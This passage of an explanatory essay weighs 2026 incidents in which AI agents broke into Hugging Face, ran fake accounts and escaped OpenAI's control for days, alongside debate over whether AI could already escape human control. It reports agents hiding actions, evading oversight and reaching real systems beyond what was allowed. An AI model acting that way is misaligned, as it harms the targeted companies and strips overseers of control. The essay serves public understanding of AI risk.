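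The complaint about OpenAI's first report has some merit, since the report called the models' abilities "state-of-the-art" while announcing that they had broken into another company. But Hugging Face detected the attack itself, and a government institute documented the fake accounts, so the companies didn't invent the incidents. The publicity has also brought legal trouble. AI Central's own article mentions a federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic and a subpoena for OpenAI. A lawyer quoted by SC Media warned that companies using such incidents for marketing are "playing with fire", because prosecutors may take an interest.

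Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said executives express more fear in private than in the press. His resignation makes his sincerity easier to believe, but he could still be wrong. Someone can also think the companies are careless without expecting extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned later that autumn over the company's safety culture. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, notes that Robinson isn't especially worried about existential risk.

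### Whether AI could already escape control

In February 2026, an expert panel chaired by Bengio judged in the International AI Safety Report that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Scribner and International Business Times both cited this judgement in September, after the incidents, and neither mentioned a revision.

OpenAI's conclusion in August sounds different because it concerns something much smaller than what the panel had in mind. The company wrote that today's capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". OpenAI lost control of some agents for days before shutting them down, and UK AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert. Neither organisation reported an agent that resisted being switched off.

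Scribner lists what AI would have to do much better before it could threaten humanity's control: plan by itself over long periods, hide its actions, evade oversight, gain access to real systems and resist shutdown. The agents of 2026 did all of these to some degree except resist shutdown. But they were clumsy. The Hugging Face agents got in one another's way, and a suspicious maintainer was enough to defeat the fake accounts. Christiano can accept the panel's judgement about the systems of early 2026 and still see a meaningful risk in the very near term, because his warning depends on how quickly later systems improve.
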